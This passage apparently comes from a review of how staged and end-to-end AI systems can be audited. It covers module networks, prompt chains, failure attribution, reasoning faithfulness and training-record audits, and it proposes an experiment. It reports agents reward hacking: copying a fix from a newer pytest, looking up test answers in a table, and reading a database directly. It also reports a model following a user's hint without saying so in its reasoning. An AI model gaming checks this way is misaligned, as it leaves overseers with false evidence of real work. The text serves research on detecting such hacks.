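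The best choice depends on what the reader wants to do. An expert who wants to add knowledge to an accurate model may reasonably accept some leakage. An auditor who wants to rule out a forbidden influence, such as nationality in a loan decision, needs to restrict everything that reaches the decision stage and may have to accept lower accuracy.

### Modules that do some other job

A stage can also mislead readers if it does a different job from the one in its name. In Subramanian and colleagues' picture-checking networks, modules trained only on final answers often failed to mark the right objects. In one example, a module that should have found all the llamas in a picture found none, apparently because its input also included the word "eating" from elsewhere in the sentence, and no llama in the picture was eating. In another, the find module gave meaningless results, but the counting module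 still produced the correct number because it had direct access to the picture.

They ran similar tests on questions about written passages, such as football reports. To find the longest touchdown, one module should find every touchdown and another should pick the longest. When the researchers removed the modules for sorting and comparing, the find module had to do part of that work, and its output became harder to interpret. A stage's name therefore reliably describes what the stage does only if the rest of the system can do the other work.

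A shortcut around the modules had a similar effect. When the researchers gave one version a module that could take an answer straight from the passage without intermediate steps, its answer score rose from 60.8 to 63.5, but the other modules' outputs moved further from what human annotators had marked. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that language models, too, increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

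Training modules on their own jobs helped with the written passages, as it had with pictures. The researchers used simple rules to work out what some modules should produce and trained them on those results. The modules' average deviation from the human annotations fell from 11.2 to 6.5. The score for answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7, whereas improving the modules had lowered accuracy somewhat on pictures.

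Training the modules directly also helped with unfamiliar questions. A network trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on minimums and "less than", scored 32.3 without direct training of its modules and 78.3 with it. But in similar tests with pictures, the networks whose modules did their jobs best had no such advantage, and the network with the least reliable modules tended to do best. Good performance on new cases therefore doesn't reliably show that the modules are doing what their names suggest.

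An auditor who checks a module on a few common examples cannot assume that it works everywhere. On pictures, the find module's agreement with human annotators averaged 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins.

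## Finding the faulty stage

Suppose a staged system recommends a medical treatment that the evidence doesn't support. An auditor has to detect that the recommendation is wrong, find the stage that failed, explain the failure, and check that a correction works. Dividing a system into stages may help with some of these tasks but not others.

### What users of chained prompts reported

*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) reported an early, favourable result from people doing everyday writing tasks with LaMDA, a Google language model. The study compared typing instructions into a single text box with using a chain of prompts, where people could edit each step's input and output. In a chain for rewriting blunt feedback on a presentation, for example, the first step listed the problems, the second suggested remedies for each, and the third combined them in a friendly paragraph.

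Twenty people at a large software company each did one task with both the chain and the text box. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their control over the chain at 6.2 and over the text box at 4.5. They also rated the chain as significantly more transparent. Two judges who didn't know which method produced each result preferred the chained version in 85% and 80% of comparisons.

The chain also made people less likely to respond to bad output by running the model again without changing anything. Such reruns made up 36% of their attempts to get something better with the chain, compared with 51% with the text box. People making French flashcards for a trip to Paris deleted irrelevant topics, such as education, before the next step generated sentences about them. The researchers compare this to unit testing, in which programmers test each part of a program separately.

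However, the transparency rating recorded only whether participants agreed that the system was open about how it reached its result. The researchers did not plant faults and count how many people found them. A bad flashcard is also easy to recognise, but a reward hack usually looks like good work. Even on these simple tasks, nine participants found the chains more complex and harder to learn, and four were unsure how an edit would affect the final result.

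In a small case study in the same paper, Wu and colleagues gave a chain five charts that each broke a rule of good design. One author judged that the chain identified the broken rule in all five cases but offered a useful repair in only two.

### Detecting hacks that pass the tests

In 2026, two developers published audits of agents' complete records from training. Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes models that made 16 attempts at each training task. For many of the coding tasks, a grading model compared the attempts and inspected the code, and it could also run further tests. If it found evidence that an attempt had relied on a leaked or outside solution, it set that attempt's reward to zero. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training.

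The grader was only partly responsible for that figure, because Xiaomi had already deleted later versions of the code from the projects' histories and restricted network access. A separate "hack agent" then searched for remaining loopholes, and the developers closed them until it found no more. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so even a 1% share could mean up to 250 hacks per step.

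The Accio Team reports a lower rate in *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026), which describes Occamy-1.0, a model for office work. The team first used automatic rules to search 4,352 records for suspicious actions. Reviewers then read each record in the context of its task, and the team compared the most serious accusations with the raw sequence of actions. It confirmed a hack only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. Four records (about 0.09%) met this standard, all from attempts at the same task.

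Neither figure estimates how many hacks the auditors missed. Both also depend on narrow definitions. For example, a repair that exploits a weak test without using a leaked solution would not meet Xiaomi's standard for a confirmed hack.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for wrong repairs of any kind by running them. The repairs came from records used to train an open coding agent, and all had passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 repairs that differed from the reference solution, and 169 of them (19.4%) behaved differently from it in a situation that the bug report described. A language model judged 60 of these 169 to be wrong (6.9% of the 873). A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and judged 32 more to be wrong. No person checked the labels, and some of the wrong repairs may be ordinary mistakes. Others were plainly hacks, such as one that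 recognised the random numbers used in the test and looked up the answers in a table.

This method needs only the finished code and a reference solution, so it works without stages or logs. It is also more reliable than asking a model to read the code. Rajan had an AI judge assess whether new tests would block known exploits, then ran the tests to check. Of the judge's 61 "yes" verdicts, 30 were wrong. But an auditor can't run a literature review or a business plan, so audits of such work depend more on how the system reached its result.

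### Naming the agent and the step

Locating a fault is difficult even in systems with distinct parts and readable messages. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. One was Magentic-One, which has five specialised agents, including one that browses the web and one that reads files. The other 126 came from an algorithm that assembles a team for each task.

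The researchers wanted to find each failure's decisive error. Let Z be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step t is decisive if

Z = 1 in the original record, and Z = 0 after correcting step t.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

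The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, search the records for the mistake in three ways. It read the whole record at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the record contained the mistake. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, and over runs with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
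|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for finding the faulty step was barely better than guessing, and the method that best identified the agent at fault found the step less often than guessing would. On the longest records, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive errors. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was better than GPT-4o at finding the step in Magentic-One's records, but was right only 13.8% of the time.

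The methods were more useful for finding patterns. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures in Magentic-One. A developer could therefore learn which part to improve first, even though the individual verdicts were unreliable.

Methods have improved since then. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to represent the text of each step, then looks for steps that break the pattern of the record. It locates errors significantly better than earlier methods that ask a language model directly, and at lower cost. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) models how a mistake spreads to later steps. It reports the best step accuracy of the methods it compared, on both kinds of system, but every method was still markedly worse at identifying the faulty step than at identifying the faulty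 agent.

Part of this gap comes from the measures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one record, so an auditor can name the right agent but the wrong step. If the agent acted 30 times, an auditor who named it correctly would still have 30 steps to check.

Newer tests also have more dependable labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures. Its creators took successful records, inserted one error into each, and kept only the cases in which the error caused a failure, so they knew where each failure began. However, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these records have more than one acceptable answer.

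Auditors of difficult work often won't know the correct result, which makes the faulty stage harder to find. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the correct answers, the step-by-step method's accuracy on the algorithm's teams fell from 25.5% to 15.3%. *BLADE* (2026) therefore tests its method without reference answers and removes information that would reveal where the errors were inserted.

All this research starts from a known failure. If Z comes from the check that the agent fooled, a reward hack counts as a success (Z = 0), so the search for a decisive error would never begin. To use these methods on hacks, an auditor would first need a better measure of whether the system achieved its real goal.

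### Whether the steps explain the answer

An auditor who has found a suspicious step still needs to find out whether it affected the result. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether dividing a question makes a model's stated reasoning a better guide to its answer. They gave an Anthropic model 1,200 questions, such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

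The model answered in three ways. It wrote an ordinary chain of thought, wrote and answered sub-questions in one continuous text, or answered each sub-question in a separate call that did not include the original question. In the third version, one call might contain only the question "When did The Shins form?" A final call then received the original question and all the sub-answers.

The researchers inserted a mistake into one step, had the model redo the later steps, and checked whether the final answer changed. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and the researchers measured how far accuracy fell.

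| Form of reasoning | Accuracy | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one text | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in separate calls | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Writing sub-questions made the answer depend more on the written steps, but it did not protect the model from the user's suggestion. Using separate calls did protect it, because most of the reasoning took place in calls that did not include the suggestion. When the model did follow a suggestion, the researchers never found this stated in its reasoning, so someone reading a chain of thought would have missed the cause.

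Separation did not make the explanation complete. The final call still included the original question and the user's suggestion, so the model could ignore the sub-answers. About two-thirds of the answers stayed the same after a mistake was inserted, although some of those mistakes may not have mattered. Separation also lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. If an answer depends more on each step, an accidental mistake in one step is more likely to make the answer wrong.

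This was one model from 2023, answering multiple-choice questions. In more recent experiments by Somov and colleagues, models followed edited checklists much more reliably when an external tool computed the answer, which supports the general principle. Both studies tested whether a step influences the answer. An auditor who finds that a wrong date changed the answer still has to find out why the model wrote that date.

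### When a correction makes things worse

Correcting a faulty stage does not always improve the final result. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a system that captions pictures in three stages. A detector lists words for what it detects in the picture, a language model turns those words into 500 possible captions without access to the picture, and a ranker chooses the caption that fits the picture best. Its developers had trained each stage separately.

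For 1,000 pictures, the researchers paid people online to correct the output of one stage at a time, fed the corrections back into the system, and had other people judge the new captions.

| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Objects in the detector's list | 69.1% |
| Activities in the detector's list | 57.1% |
| Both objects and activities | 68.0% |
| The language model's captions | 59.3% |
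| The ranker's choice | 73.6% |
| All three stages | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse on average. The difference is only seven pictures in 1,000, so it could be chance, but a correction can make an individual caption worse than the original. For example, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After people corrected the list, the language model assigned such a low probability to a bear in glasses that it wrote about a person instead.

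An error can also come from several stages. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had output the word with low confidence, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the ranker had selected that sentence. A better decision at any of the three stages might have prevented the error.

This is a problem for the definition of a decisive error, because Zhang and colleagues assume that later steps will adjust correctly once a step is corrected. In the captioning system, the later stages often responded badly to a correct input. To find out whether a repair will work, an auditor therefore has to run the rest of the system unchanged.

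The study is also evidence for using stages. Nushi and colleagues could test each correction only because people could read and replace what passed between the stages. The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help most, but the experiment showed that improving the ranker would help more. The full set of corrections cost $1,850, far less than building three better components to see which helped most.

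### How much a log can do

The agents in the two training audits did not work in a fixed series of stages, although Occamy-1.0 could delegate parts of a task to other agents. Their logs still exposed some hacks. In one of Xiaomi's examples, an agent had to repair a bug in pytest, a program for testing software. It wrote that it would look for a more recent fix, then installed a newer version of pytest and read the solution there. Because the log recorded the agent's commands and its stated reason, an auditor could detect, locate and largely explain this hack without any division into stages.

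A log has to be thorough for an auditor to find the faulty stage. The Accio Team's records include the exact text the model received and wrote, the effects of its tools, and the state of files and online services. They also show when the software shortened the history the model could see. Otherwise, an auditor might blame an agent for ignoring an instruction it could no longer see.

Logs can also help with correction. If developers save the state of the files and services at each step, they can return to any of those steps, change one action and let the agent continue. This gives an auditor some of the control that a staged system offers, although the agent may find another route to the same hack.

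Enforced stages can limit what could have influenced a result, which a log can't do. Suppose only one stage of a coding system can use the internet, and it passes on a short list of documents. If the final program contains a copied solution, the auditor can start with that list. With a single agent that can use the internet at any time, the auditor may have to search the whole record. The advantage disappears if the list can carry hidden information, as the leakage experiments showed.

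Stages and logs won't help an auditor who looks for the fault only in the agent. The four hacks in the Occamy-1.0 audit came from one task, and the Accio Team attributes them to defects in tasks and evaluation rather than strategic deception by the model. Four attempts at one task are weak evidence about the model in general, but they show that comparing records is useful. In another case, a task required a tool that did not work, and agents could still earn a reward by reading the underlying database directly. Correcting an agent's behaviour would not stop that task from rewarding the same hack.

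### A direct comparison

None of these studies gave auditors the same task in both staged and end-to-end form, so they can't show how much stages add to a good log. An experiment could measure this with software repairs. One version of the system would be a single agent, trained end to end. The other would have separate stages to diagnose the bug, write the repair and test it, each trained on its own job. Both would start from the same model and use the same tools and amount of computing. The researchers would divide auditors at random among four conditions:

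| System | What the auditor receives |
|---|---|
| Single agent | The finished repair |
| Single agent | The repair and a complete log |
| Single agent | The same log, divided afterwards under headings such as "diagnosis" and "repair" |
| Staged system | The repair and a complete log, with what each stage passed on |

The difference between the first two conditions would measure the value of logging. The third would show how much headings help by making a log easier to read. Any further advantage in the fourth would come from building and training the system in stages.

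The researchers could plant hacks the way Who&When Pro planted errors. They would insert a hack into an honest record, let the system continue, and keep the result only if it passed the visible tests and failed hidden tests of the real goal. Some hacks should take one step and others several. The main comparison should use only hacks possible in both systems, because a hack that the stages make impossible is a success for prevention, not for auditing. Planted hacks may be easier to spot than ones that develop in training, so a second set of records should come from training both systems on the same flawed tests.

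The auditors would also need honest records, in realistic proportions. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest records. If half of the records contain hacks, about 95% of its flags are correct. If only 1% do, which may be closer to the rate in training, about 15% are correct. A method that does well on a balanced test could therefore give developers mostly false alarms in practice.

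Every auditor should get the same amount of time per record. The experts who labelled failures for Zhang and colleagues took about 27 minutes per failure, so 100 audits in each of the four conditions would take roughly 180 hours. Results for human and AI auditors should be reported separately, because a long log may be much harder for a person to work through than for an AI.

Each part of the audit needs its own measure:

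- For detection, the researchers would count both the hacks caught and the honest attempts wrongly accused.
- For location, auditors in every condition would have to name the action where the hack began. Naming one of three stages is right a third of the time by chance, while naming one of 60 actions is right less than 2% of the time, so scores for stages and actions are not comparable.
- For explanation, auditors would predict how the result would change if the system repeated the task with one action altered. This tests whether an explanation is correct, not just whether it sounds convincing.
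- For correction, the researchers would apply each auditor's proposed repair and run the whole system again, both on the same task and on new ones. The hidden tests would then show whether the repair had removed the hack and whether it had broken anything else.
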